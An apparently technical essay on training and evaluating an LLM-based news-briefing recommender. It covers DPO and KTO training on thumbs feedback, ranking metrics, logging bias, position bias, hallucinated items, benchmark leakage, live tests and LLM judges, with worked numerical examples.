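Nearly all the gain on books came from using more rejected items, whichever formula the researchers used. The language models' film scores are all multiples of 1/95, so the film test probably had 95 cases, and S-DPO led by only three. S-DPO still saves computation, because it processes the chosen item once instead of once per pair.

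The "rejected" items were random ones that nobody had turned down. Engineers could use cards that got a thumbs-down instead, but they would still need a thumbs-up for the same prompt.

### Training on single thumbs

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, needs only a label of good or bad for each output, which is what a thumb provides. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With *r* now standing for log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)], the loss on one output is

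λ₊ × [1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*₀))] for a thumbs-up, and

λ₋ × [1 − σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*))] for a thumbs-down.

The reference point *z*₀ measures how far the model in training has moved from the frozen copy over its outputs in general. It replaces the second item in a pair. If training raises the probability of a liked card by a crude change that affects every output, *z*₀ rises too and the loss stays the same. To reduce the loss, the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked cards. Calculating *z*₀ exactly would take too long, so engineers estimate it by matching the prompts in each batch with outputs that belong to other prompts.

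The weights λ₊ and λ₋ compensate for unequal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the good examples should usually have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With 14 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, each thumbs-up would count as much as 2.1 to 3.2 thumbs-down. Where avoiding bad outputs matters most, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight than the good ones. The weights don't remove response bias. If the people who bother to press thumbs-down are mostly tired of football, reweighting leaves football's share of the complaints unchanged.

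Because σ flattens at both ends, examples far from the reference point have little effect. This protects the model from some ratings given by mistake, though the model may also fail to learn from a difficult but correct example.

KTO matched or beat DPO on chat models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one of these models, it still did so after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good examples. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which left no pairs, and the KTO-trained model did about as well as one trained with DPO on the full pairs.

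The phone maker OPPO has since used KTO in a live recommender. Its assistant, Xiaobu, has more than 150 million monthly users and suggests what they might ask next, such as "Help me clean the speaker" after someone has dropped a phone in water. *ToolRec* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained the model behind these suggestions on clicks. The researchers ruled out DPO because a live service can't realistically collect a good and a bad example for the same conversation. Instead, they labelled each set of suggestions good if the user clicked any of them and bad otherwise.

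They also adjusted the weights. A click from someone who clicks often counted for less than usual, and a set of suggestions they ignored counted for more. For people who seldom click, the reverse applied. Clicked suggestions that operate a phone function received extra weight, and ignored ones received none. In a one-week A/B test in April 2026, each version served 5 per cent of traffic.

| Version | Click rate | Relevance | Click rate, frequent clickers | Click rate, rare clickers |
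|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.95% | 97.1% | 83.30% | 9.39% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.98% | 95.9% | 83.20% | 9.38% |
| Plain KTO | 31.67% | 95.6% | 84.17% | 9.04% |
| Weighted KTO | 31.98% | 95.7% | 83.58% | 9.45% |

Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the click rate, while weighted KTO raised it by 3.3 per cent. A language model scored the relevance of 1,000 samples per version, so a drop of about 1.4 points in any one version could be chance. But all three trained versions scored lower than the original, and Luo and colleagues accept that training on clicks made the suggestions fit the conversation somewhat less closely.

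This is good evidence that preference training on unpaired labels can work in a deployed recommender, but weaker evidence about thumbs, because ignoring a suggestion is a much less clear sign of dislike than giving it a thumbs-down.

### One thumbs-down on football, and what happens to cricket

Suppose a reader who enjoys cricket presses thumbs-down on a football card, and the service adds "less football" to her profile. The service uses Meta's formula with α at 0.5 and drops any card whose profile-match score is below −0.5. The next football card has a match score of −0.8, so the service drops it. A cricket card has a match score of 0 because the profile doesn't mention cricket. Its predicted engagement is 0.6, so its final score is still 0.3.

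If the language model had written "less sport", the cricket card might have scored −0.7 and disappeared too, just as the shopper who disliked bulky footwear also lost her sandals. The step that adds related interests makes this mistake easy to make. A reason attached to the thumb would help, and the cricket fan can correct the profile herself if she notices that cricket has disappeared.

Suppose the engineers use the same thumbs-down as a training example. For simplicity, let the model's score for a match report be the sum of one number for sport and one for the particular game. The model gave the football card a 60 per cent chance of a thumbs-up. One step of logistic regression on this example alone, with a step size of 0.1, would lower both numbers by 0.06. The score for football reports would fall by 0.12, and the score for cricket reports would fall by 0.06 because it includes the same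 number for sport.

In a training run that averages over a million presses, one reader's press contributes a millionth of each step, and her next briefing will probably look the same. But if 50,000 of the presses are complaints about football, the recommender will show noticeably less football. It will also show less cricket, unless enough cricket fans have pressed thumbs-up to offset the complaints. A language model has no separate number for sport, but its weights also affect many subjects at once. Because each prompt contains the reader's profile, the model may learn to show less football only to readers with certain interests. This works to the extent that their profiles differ from those of football fans.

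A reader can't find or delete the effect that her thumbs-up or thumbs-down had on the model. To remove it, the engineers would have to take her rating out of the training data and retrain the model.

### One model for everyone, or a profile for each reader

Shared training lets people who have given no feedback benefit from those who have, as pooling does in a preference model. It also helps with complaints that apply to nearly everyone, such as misleading explanations. No single reader will press thumbs-down on enough of these to teach a model to write better ones, but thousands of readers together might. The YouTube researchers pooled responses for a similar reason, to reduce the noise in any one person's behaviour.

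The pool doesn't represent people equally, however. If 100 readers press a thumb every day and 900 press one a month, the first group supplies 77 per cent of the thumbs in a 30-day month. When labels for the same prompt conflict, KTO with equal weights favours the majority. In a recommender that means the majority of presses, which could come from a tenth of the readers. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that favouring the majority could make people's preferences more alike, because the models people use also shape what they like.

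This happened at OPPO, where plain KTO raised the click rate among frequent clickers by 1 per cent and lowered it among rare clickers by 3.7 per cent. The weighted version raised it slightly for both groups. That supports weighting by how often people respond, but the researchers changed the weights for phone functions at the same time and didn't report the two groups separately for each change. Wang and colleagues also found that active users on the video service gained more new interests than others, possibly because they had given more of the feedback. Active users also have more chances to try a new topic, so this result is harder to interpret.

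Personal profiles avoid that problem but can treat a passing mood as a lasting preference. A reader whose club has just been relegated might press thumbs-down on three football cards in a week. A system that strengthens recurring entries could record a firm dislike and remove every football card, leaving her none to give a thumbs-up. The evidence for this danger is mostly reasoning and examples. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* states that an editable profile can accommodate temporary changes of mood, but doesn't measure how often moods become lasting entries. Dating each entry and occasionally showing a football card to test whether the dislike still holds would limit the damage.

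Training can also make a passing mood affect later recommendations. If thousands of supporters press thumbs-down on the night their team is relegated, and the engineers train on that week's data, the model may recommend less football until the next training run. *Align³GR* argues more generally that training on a fixed set of preferences limits how well a recommender can follow changing interests.

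The reasons that the briefing offers after a thumb suggest which feedback should go into shared training and which into the reader's own profile. "The explanation is wrong" should go into shared training, once someone has checked the complaint. "Enough about this topic for now" should go into the reader's profile, with an end date. A thumbs-down on football with no reason given is also safer in the profile, where a mistake would mean only that one reader sees less cricket, and she can correct it. Whatever goes into shared training, the engineers should check the results separately for readers who press the thumbs often and those who rarely do. At OPPO, the overall click rate rose under plain KTO while the people who clicked least clicked even less.

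## Measuring whether one ranking is better than another

After engineers change the briefing, they need to know whether the new version ranks better than the old one. They usually start by running both versions on data from past mornings and comparing each list with the logged thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To do this, they need a way to give each list a numerical score.

### Three scores for one list

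Suppose the first five cards of a reader's briefing got a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a thumbs-up, no rating and a thumbs-down. The simplest score is precision at *k*, the share of the top *k* cards that she liked:

precision@*k* = liked cards in the top *k* / *k*.

Precision@5 is 2/5, or 40 per cent. Recall at *k* is the share of all the cards she liked that made it into the top *k*:

recall@*k* = liked cards in the top *k* / all liked cards among the candidates.

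If she liked only those two, recall@5 is 100 per cent. If she also liked a third candidate that this list leaves out, recall@5 is 67 per cent. Recall is particularly useful for testing retrieval, because a card missed at that stage cannot be recovered later.

Neither score depends on the order of the cards within the top *k*. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, does. Each card has a gain, here 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for anything else, and the gain counts for less further down the list:

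DCG@*k* = Σ gainᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1),

where the sum runs over positions *i* from 1 to *k*. A liked card counts for 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.39 in fifth. The reader's list has liked cards in first and third place, so its DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best possible order would put both at the top, for an ideal DCG of 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. NDCG is the ratio:

NDCG@5 = 1.5 / 1.631 = 0.92.

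If she also liked the candidate that the list left out, the ideal would rise to 2.131 and NDCG would fall to 0.70. A reader who gave no thumbs-up has an ideal of zero, so her NDCG is undefined and the average over readers excludes her.

The list gets a high score, 0.92, even though the reader disliked two of its five cards. The disliked cards have a gain of 0, the same as the card she ignored. If the engineers replaced both with cards she would have scrolled past, the list would be better for her, but the score would stay at 0.92.

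One solution is to give a thumbs-down a gain of −1, which lowers the DCG to 0.48. The score then depends on how the engineers calculate the ideal DCG. If there are enough harmless candidates to fill the other three places, the ideal is still 1.631 and the score is 0.30. But if they calculate the ideal by rearranging only the cards on the list, a list with one liked card and two disliked ones has an ideal of −0.13, and dividing by a negative number makes worse orders score higher.

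The team also has to choose the size of the penalty, as it does the weight *w* on predicted dislikes, because the thumbs data can't determine it. It is often clearer to leave NDCG unchanged and report the number of disliked cards in the top *k* beside it. The team can then require that a new version make neither figure worse.

### Why stored thumbs favour the old version

The thumbs in the log come from lists produced by the old version. Suppose a new version keeps the reader's first card, which she liked, and fills the other four places with articles she has never seen. She would like three of them, so the new list's true precision is 80 per cent. But the log has no thumbs for the new cards, and the standard calculation counts every card without a thumbs-up as a failure. It gives the new list a precision of 20 per cent and an NDCG of 0.61, compared with 40 per cent and 0.92 for the old one.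 A new version that repeats most of the old one's cards avoids this penalty, whether or not those cards are good.

The same rule favors popular items, as Otero and Parapar (2026) explain in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*. Most recorded feedback concerns popular items, so if a recommender sticks to them, more of its recommendations appear in the log.

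In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*, Que, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading ordinary logs can be. They trained a small set of recommenders and scored each one twice, once on ordinary held-out records, which depend on what people happened to see, and once on test data that largely avoid this problem. For KuaiRec, a collection of video records, the second kind of data came from about 1,400 people who had given feedback on each of 3,300 videos. For Coat, they came from 290 shoppers who had each rated 16 randomly chosen coats.

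On KuaiRec, the NDCG@20 scores from the ordinary test and the fairer one had a correlation of 0.03. On Coat, the correlation for NDCG@3 was −0.78, so the recommenders that looked best in the ordinary test tended to do worst in the fairer one. Recall scores agreed somewhat better, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.38 at the same list lengths. With fewer than ten recommenders, the 0.03 is compatible with a strong correlation in either direction, but neither NDCG result gives engineers a reason to trust an ordinary log.

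*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) similarly compares sparse logs with dense feedback. It found that agreement between the two depended on the data set and on what the dense feedback measured, and that no test design was best everywhere.

The table shows what happens to the new list in the example under four ways of treating unrated cards.

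| Treatment of unrated cards | Measured precision | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 20% | Readers like nothing that they haven't rated |
| Drop them | 100% | Readers would like unrated cards as often as rated ones |
| Collect new judgements | 80% | The people who judge them resemble the other readers |
| Reweight the log | Needs many lists | Every card had a known chance of appearing and getting a rating |

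Dropping the unrated cards takes no extra work, but the new list is then judged on only one card. It can also favor a version that fills its list with obscure articles, because nobody has rated them and they are left out of the calculation.

Researchers who test search engines have long collected new judgements by pooling. They combine the top results from every system under comparison and ask people to judge only those. Otero and Parapar point out that this is harder for recommenders. One judge can decide for everybody whether a page answers a query, but only the reader knows whether she wants an article about rail fares. The briefing would need a panel of readers willing to rate whole lists. The pool also goes out of date, because next month's version will show cards that aren't in it. Some researchers fill the gaps with a language model's judgements.

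Reweighting uses the inverse-probability weights described earlier, so it can't help with cards that the old version would never have shown. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) used reweighted logs to rank six recommenders, then compared that ranking with the correct one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. τ was 0.80 when the goal was accuracy and −0.40 when it was variety. Six systems are too few for statistical significance, but the negative τ has a plausible explanation. The logs came mostly from lists of popular items, so they held little evidence about varied lists.

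### When the order of the candidates matters

A language model reads its candidates one after another, so their order can affect the ranking even when it means nothing. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three small open models the same 25 films or books in 20 different orders. They took the rankings from the models' probabilities, so the same prompt always produced the same ranking and only the shuffling could change it.

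The average τ between shuffles ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, depending on the model and the data. At those values, two shuffles put 45 to 63 of the 300 possible pairs in opposite orders.

The best place for an item in the prompt depends on the model. One of the three, a Llama model, put films in its top five less often when they came early in the prompt. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) reports the opposite for DeepSeek-R1, which ranked the right product noticeably better when it came first. If every case in an evaluation set lists the right card in the same place, a model can gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to the reader.

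Engineers can check whether the order of the candidates affects the ranking by running each stored case several times, shuffling the candidates each time, and calculating τ between the results. An accuracy score won't reveal the problem. In Bito and colleagues' tests, one correction method was the best at getting a relevant item into the top five on every model and data set, yet its τ between shuffles was always below 0.13.

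The remedies take extra computation. Averaging the rankings from three shuffles raised τ to between 0.72 and 0.80. Having the model pick one item, removing it and reshuffling the rest raised τ to between 0.76 and 0.83, but took 25 runs in sequence. *Reasoning to Rank* removes the dependence on order completely by scoring each candidate separately, but the model then can't detect that two candidates cover the same story.

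### Different lists from the same prompt

A language model may also return different lists when nothing in the prompt has changed. Some of this variation is deliberate, because services often let the model choose at random among probable continuations, with a setting called temperature controlling how much the choices vary. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, repeating each one 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States. Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32 per cent of the time. On average, 60 per cent of the items that appeared in either answer appeared in both. For two lists of ten, that would mean seven or eight items in common.

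*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) found similar overlaps, of 50 to 61 per cent, when it repeated shopping questions 30 times in a day. The systems in both studies could search the web before answering, which may account for some of the variation. The briefing's model works from a fixed list of candidates, so it may vary less.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) warns that this doesn't guarantee identical output from a model that runs on another company's servers. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), which tested two models that are now old, exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent with a small Llama model.

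Engineers can check how much scores vary by chance by running the old version more than once on the same cases and comparing the results. Suppose the NDCG of a typical case varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the engineers run 100 cases once on each version, this variation alone gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of 0.014, so they can't distinguish a gain of 0.01 from chance. Running each case five times on each version reduces the standard error to 0.006.

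Finding which card usually comes first for a particular reader can take many more runs. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs almost always identified the most frequent first item if it led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points. When the gap was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it about half the time and 25 runs about 60 per cent of the time. Stability also differed far more between individual questions than between topics or products, so testing on a few mornings may misrepresent how stable the briefing is.

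### Items that don't exist

A model that writes titles instead of choosing from a list can recommend something the service doesn't have. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) gave four models each person's 30 most recent choices and asked for ten recommendations, without restricting them to the catalogue. The share of recommendations missing from the catalogue was 0.6 to 2.7 per cent for MovieLens films, 11.6 to 38.7 per cent for businesses on Yelp and 49.3 to 61.0 per cent for toys on Amazon. The models' training data probably included most of the films many times and few of the toys.

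Invented items are hard to count accurately. Exact matching recognised only half of the titles that a person confirmed were in the catalogues, because a model may write "Se7en" where the catalogue has "Seven". A popular looser rule accepts any title that contains all the words of a shorter catalogue entry. On a sample of toys, that rule counted 6 per cent as invented, while a person counted 51 per cent. Ravikumar chose a matching method by testing several against 201 human judgements. Asking the models how confident they were didn't help, because their average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 while their accuracy ranged from 39 to 99 per cent.

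These rates are for models working from memory, and other designs do much better. *SRBench* (2026) found rates generally below 0.01 per cent for Llama models that received people's full histories, though one of them reached 7.44 per cent on beauty products when it saw only five past items. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) blocks any continuation that doesn't lead to a catalogue title, which prevents invented items altogether, but the model can still recommend the same title twice.

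In the briefing, the model can return the numbers of its chosen candidates instead of their headlines. A short program can then confirm that every number is on the list and that none appears twice.

### Test data the model has already seen

Many published tests of recommenders use MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and language models have been trained on some of it. In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) gave models film ID numbers from the MovieLens-1M version and asked for the titles. GPT-4o, since superseded, got 81 per cent right and also reproduced 9 per cent of the records of who rated which film.

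GPT-4o ranked a correct film first for 28 per cent of users, compared with 4 per cent for the best conventional method in the test. Within a model family, models that had memorised more usually recommended better, but this may also be because larger models are better at many things. Llama 3.3 70B beat Llama 3.1 405B on every recommendation score, although it reproduced only a quarter as many of the ratings records.

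Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, tested the effect of memory directly. They trained a language model on a tenth of a MovieLens data set, including some of the test cases, and built a recommender on that model. Its AUC was higher than that of a recommender built on the untouched model, by 29.3 per cent on the test cases used in training and by 2.6 per cent on the others. On Amazon books, the differences were 11.1 and 1.0 per cent.

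That split is the best check when engineers know what is in a model's training data. With a rented model they usually don't, but they can compare its scores on cases from before and after its training data ended. The briefing needs this check even though its thumbs are private, because the training data may include public news. If a model was trained in the summer, its data may show how a story from March turned out, so it may pick the important card using information that wasn't available that morning. This matters most when the engineers replace one language model with another, because two versions that use the same model share most of the advantage.

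### Testing on live readers

An A/B test avoids the missing ratings by letting readers see the new version's choices. It needs a lot of readers, because thumbs are rare. Suppose readers give a thumbs-down to 1.0 per cent of cards and the engineers want to detect a rise to 1.1 per cent. The number of cards needed for each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

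where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The answer is roughly 160,000 cards per version. Detecting a rise to 1.2 per cent would take only about 43,000, because the required number falls with the square of the difference.

At ten cards a day, 160,000 cards is a fortnight's reading for about 1,200 people. But the formula treats every card as independent, and one reader's cards aren't. Someone who presses thumbs-down freely does so on many of them. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying *n* by

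1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of cards per reader and ρ is the correlation between presses by the same reader. With 140 cards each and a correlation of only 0.02, the multiplier is 3.8. The test then needs more than 600,000 cards, or about 4,400 readers, for each version. Extending it to a month would help less than doubling the number of readers, because the extra cards would come from the same people.

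Interleaving gets more information from each reader by mixing the rankings from two versions in one list. In a common method, the versions take turns adding their highest-ranked card that isn't already on the list, and a coin toss decides which goes first in each round. The service records which version supplied each card. If the reader gives a thumbs-up to two of the new version's cards and a thumbs-down to one of the old version's, the new version has done better on that list.

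Because the same reader judges both versions on the same morning, it matters much less whether she is generous or strict. Interleaving therefore usually needs far fewer readers than an A/B test to find out which version picks better cards. But nobody sees a complete list from the new version, so interleaving can't show whether its ten cards are too alike or whether readers would cancel their subscriptions after a month. A team could use interleaving to choose among several candidates and then run an A/B test on the winner.

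### How well offline scores predict live results

*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) observes that most published research on recommenders uses only offline tests, because few academics have access to a live service. The evidence on whether those tests predict live results therefore comes mainly from companies.

*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) reports one of the more careful comparisons, run at the German online shop OTTO. Wilm and Normann trained one conventional recommender with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting purchases. They then gave each of five random groups of shoppers a different setting for two weeks in 2024, during which the shop displayed 26.5 million recommendations.

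A setting with 1 per cent more recall@20 offline got about 0.9 per cent more clicks, but the purchase rate after each click was 0.2 per cent lower. Total sales still rose, but a team that looked only at recall would have missed the drop in purchase rate. A separate offline score, the share of correctly predicted clicks that led to an order, predicted the live purchase rate.

This is good evidence that recall predicts clicks when engineers adjust one model along one scale, but weaker evidence about larger changes, such as a new language model, which can alter the explanations and the mix of topics as well as the ranking. The analysis also counted each displayed recommendation as a separate observation, so its margins of error are probably too narrow.

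An offline gain can also be far larger than the live gain, as it was when Google trained its retrieval model on dislikes.

The briefing's engineers can collect their own evidence by recording the offline and live results of every change that reaches an A/B test. After a few dozen changes, they will know how often a rise in NDCG came with more thumbs-up, and how large the rise had to be. The record will be lopsided if they run live tests only on versions that do well offline, so they should occasionally test one that scored slightly worse but looks harmless.

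### What the scores leave out

Precision, recall and NDCG add up the merits of individual cards, so they don't penalize repetition. Suppose a reader has given a thumbs-up to five stories about the new tram line on five different mornings. If all five become candidates on the same day, a list of just those stories has an NDCG@5 of 1, though she would probably have preferred one of them alongside other news.

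Engineers can measure variety separately, for example by counting the topics on a list or averaging the differences between its articles' embeddings. They then have to decide how much variety readers want, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single card is weak evidence of that.

Offline tests also miss repetition from day to day, because they usually score each morning separately. An excellent article about rail fares can earn full marks on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. To catch this, the engineers have to replay several mornings in a row, add each day's list to the next day's history and count the cards that reappear.

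None of the three scores measures the wording on the card. Two versions that choose the same ten articles in the same order get identical scores, even if one introduces the notice of a cancelled flight with "Great news for your travel plans!"

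## Using a language model to judge recommendations

A panel of readers could rate the cards that the stored thumbs don't cover, but this is expensive. *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?* (Penha, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier project that spent more than 10,000 Canadian dollars on film ratings from 51 people.

An LLM judge is a cheaper option. It is a large language model that is given a person's history and a recommendation, and predicts whether the person would approve of it. *SAER* (Liu, Regulagedda and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at Amazon that compared two recommenders for 200 customers in about half an hour, for $28.

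The argument for relying on such a judge has three premises:

1. A person's history, or a profile written from it, contains enough information to predict her judgement.
2. The language model draws the right conclusion from that information.
3. A judge that agrees with people about single items will also agree with them about which recommender is better.

### How much a history reveals

*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues at Spotify, 2025) compared the judgments of a language model, GPT-4.1, with those of 47 listeners. GPT-4.1 turned each person's last 90 days of listening into a short profile of their interests and habits. The listeners then saw three episodes from each of two recommenders, without knowing which recommender was which. They rated how well each episode matched their interests and chose the better set. GPT-4.1 judged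 the same episodes, once from the profile and once from the raw history. For comparison, a simple program measured how closely each episode's description resembled the profile.

| Judge | AUC on 277 episode ratings | Agreed with the listener about the better set |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with profile | 0.644 | 31 of 47 |
| Language model with raw history | 0.648 | 29 of 47 |
| Text similarity | 0.487 | 24 of 47 |

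The condensed profile worked about as well as the full history. Neither predicted people's judgements very well, given that guessing would score an AUC of 0.5. With only 47 listeners, the agreement rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the two-listener gap between profile and history could easily be due to chance.

The listeners' comments suggest why. Some said that their profile left out favourite hosts or gave too much weight to what they had played lately. Their ratings also depended on a show's tone and on whether they wanted something familiar that day, and a listening history records these poorly or not at all.

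More history helps, up to a point. The Spotify judge's accuracy rose from 51 to 59 per cent when the profile drew on 20 episodes instead of 5. Penha and colleagues gave GPT-5 up to 1,000 films from each person's history, and found that longer histories and fuller film descriptions both improved its agreement with people. Que and colleagues cut coat shoppers' histories to a tenth, which left one or two items each. The judge's ranking of several recommenders by NDCG was then closer to the reverse of the correct order than to the correct order.

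A judge for the briefing would therefore have the least information about new readers. It would also lack anything the service hasn't recorded, such as whether a reader has already heard the news on the radio.

### Good arguments for opposite verdicts

A model given a long history still has to decide which parts of it matter. Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, studied this problem on the Netflix homepage, which arranges titles in rows. When a viewer played a title, the researchers labelled its row "play" and the rows above it, which the viewer had scrolled past, "skip". The judge had to predict a row's label from the row itself, the viewer's history, and session details such as the time and device.

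The researchers first asked a capable language model to justify both possible answers, "play" and "skip", for each row. They then discarded every pair in which either rationale misdescribed a title, included an invented event from the person's history or gave her an unsupported trait. They kept 960 of the 1,246 pairs (77 per cent). In one of these, the rationale for "play" was that the person had recently watched light-hearted films, and the rationale for "skip" was that she had a longer record of watching intense, emotional drama. Both rationales were accurate, and she skipped the row.

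Nearly all the surviving pairs, 916 of the 960, turned on one or more of four choices:

- whether to go by recent viewing or long-term taste
- whether to consider one of a person's tastes or the whole mix
- whether to expect her to prefer popular titles or niche ones
- whether to expect her to explore or to stay with what she knows

The experiment shows that a fluent and factually correct rationale is very weak evidence that the verdict is right. An engineer who checked a judge by reading its rationales could have found both of these convincing. The experiment doesn't show that a judge would switch between the two answers without being told which one to defend, because the researchers had given the model that instruction.

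The researchers then had a small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, make predictions without any special training. The data contained equal numbers of plays and skips, but the model predicted "play" three times as often as "skip". They tried to correct this by changing the prompt, and measured the results with macro-F1. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of predicted plays that were really plays, with recall *R*, the share of real plays that the judge predicted:

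F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for plays and skips, so a judge can't do well by answering "play" every time.

| What the prompt asked for | Change in macro-F1 | "Play" predictions for each "skip" |
|---|---|---|
| Will the person play any of these? | baseline | 3.0 |
| Will the person skip these? | −26.8% | 20.1 |
| Brief reasoning, then an answer | +4.2% | 0.8 |
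| Signs of a play and signs of a skip | +0.8% | 0.9 |
| Evidence from the history | −25.9% | 24.2 |
| The type of viewer, then an answer | −18.4% | 5.8 |
| An analysis of habits over time | −28.8% | 34.2 |

Most of the elaborate prompts made the judge worse, though a short request for reasoning helped a little. Details of the current session were among the most useful inputs. Adding more history eventually stopped helping, so the researchers settled on 50 events.

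Training the judge helped much more. For each row, a larger model wrote one rationale for what the person had done and one for the opposite. The researchers fine-tuned the judge on the correct rationales, then used DPO to make it favour them over the incorrect ones. This raised macro-F1 by 32.19 per cent over the untrained judge, to within 0.1 per cent of Netflix's production evaluator, a neural network that depends on many hand-built inputs. The trained judge also predicted plays and skips about equally often.

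Fine-tuning alone gained at most 12.2 per cent, and DPO alone 28.4 per cent. The same two-step training on answers without rationales gained 30.6 per cent, so most of the improvement came from learning what people do rather than how to explain it.

This is good evidence that a small untrained model reads histories badly and that training on real outcomes can largely fix the problem. A larger model might have done better before training. Ziabari and colleagues published only relative gains, so outsiders can't tell how often the trained judge is right.

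The judge also learned from plays rather than thumbs ratings, so it treats a film that someone played and regretted as a success. If the briefing's engineers trained a judge on which cards readers opened, it would predict which cards readers open, including those with headlines that annoy them.

### Training a judge on human labels

RecGPT, the recommender on Taobao's home page, uses judges trained on people's assessments instead. Annotators checked the system's written descriptions of shoppers' interests, tags for products they might want, and explanations of recommendations. Its developers then compared the judgments of a Qwen3-based model with those of the annotators, before and after fine-tuning the model on the annotators' labels.

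| Text to judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper's interests | 67.8% | 76.9% |
| Product tags | 87.4% | 93.1% |
| Explanations | 56.8% | 89.8% |

Accuracy overstates how well the untrained judge of interests performed. Its precision was 67 per cent and its recall 98 per cent, which imply that the annotators had approved about 65 per cent of the interests. A program that approved everything would therefore have been right about 65 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the judge. The same figures imply that the judge approved about 88 per cent of the interests that annotators had rejected. Training cut that to about 39 per cent, but the judge also began to reject more of the interests that annotators had approved.

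The biggest gain was on explanations, which annotators judged by criteria that are the same for every shopper, such as accuracy and clarity. Judging a particular shopper's interests remained the hardest task, and the labels came from annotators rather than the shoppers. The results therefore support training a judge to catch a badly written or inaccurate explanation on a card, but they provide less evidence about whether it could predict a reader's thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

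### From single cards to a ranking of versions

An engineer usually wants to know which version of the briefing is better, and a judge that makes many mistakes on single cards may still get that right. Researchers test this by ranking several recommenders twice, once with people's labels and once with the judge's, and comparing the rankings with Kendall's τ. If *C* is the number of pairs of recommenders that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* the number they put in opposite orders, then without ties

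τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

The share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, or three in four when τ is 0.5.

Suppose three versions of the briefing each show 100 cards, and two judges assess them. Each judge approves every card that readers like and wrongly approves 60 of the cards that readers dislike.

| Version | Cards readers like | Approved by judge 1 | Approved by judge 2 |
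|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 85 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 75 |
| C | 50 | 75 | 95 |
| Wrong verdicts | | 60 | 60 |
| τ with readers' order | | 1 | −1 |

Both judges are wrong on 20 per cent of the cards. Judge 1 approves half the disliked cards of every version, so the versions stay in the same order. Judge 2 makes most of its mistakes on version C, perhaps because C writes enthusiastic explanations, and this reverses the order.

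More generally, let *p* be the share of a version's cards that readers like, *t* the share of liked cards that the judge approves, and *f* the share of disliked cards that it approves. Then

judged approval = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*.

If *t* and *f* are the same for every version, and *t* is larger than *f*, a better version always gets a higher score. But the third premise fails when *t* or *f* differs enough between versions, no matter how small the overall error rate is.

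Even when a judge's errors are spread evenly, they make true gaps harder to detect. Judge 1 has *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.5, so it shrinks a true gap of 10 points to 5. Detecting a gap half the size takes about four times as many cards. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a review of the use of language models in testing search engines, also describes earlier work in which scores from LLM labels were less sensitive than scores from human labels.

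In published tests, a language model's labels often rank recommenders in much the same order as people's labels do, even when many individual labels are wrong. Otero and Parapar had a language model predict ratings that 500 MovieLens users had already given. When the model had both a written profile and the users' past ratings, its predictions were off by an average of 0.91 stars out of five, yet ranking the recommenders by NDCG gave exactly the same order with its labels as with people's. With past ratings alone, its average error fell to 0.62 stars, but the ranking was no better. Penha and colleagues report a τ of 0.87 for their film judge, which means it put about 93 per cent of pairs in the right order.

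Some of this agreement comes from the design of the tests. Both sets of labels covered the same films, and a recommender got no credit for recommending a film without a label. A recommender that returned few labelled films would therefore do badly with either set.

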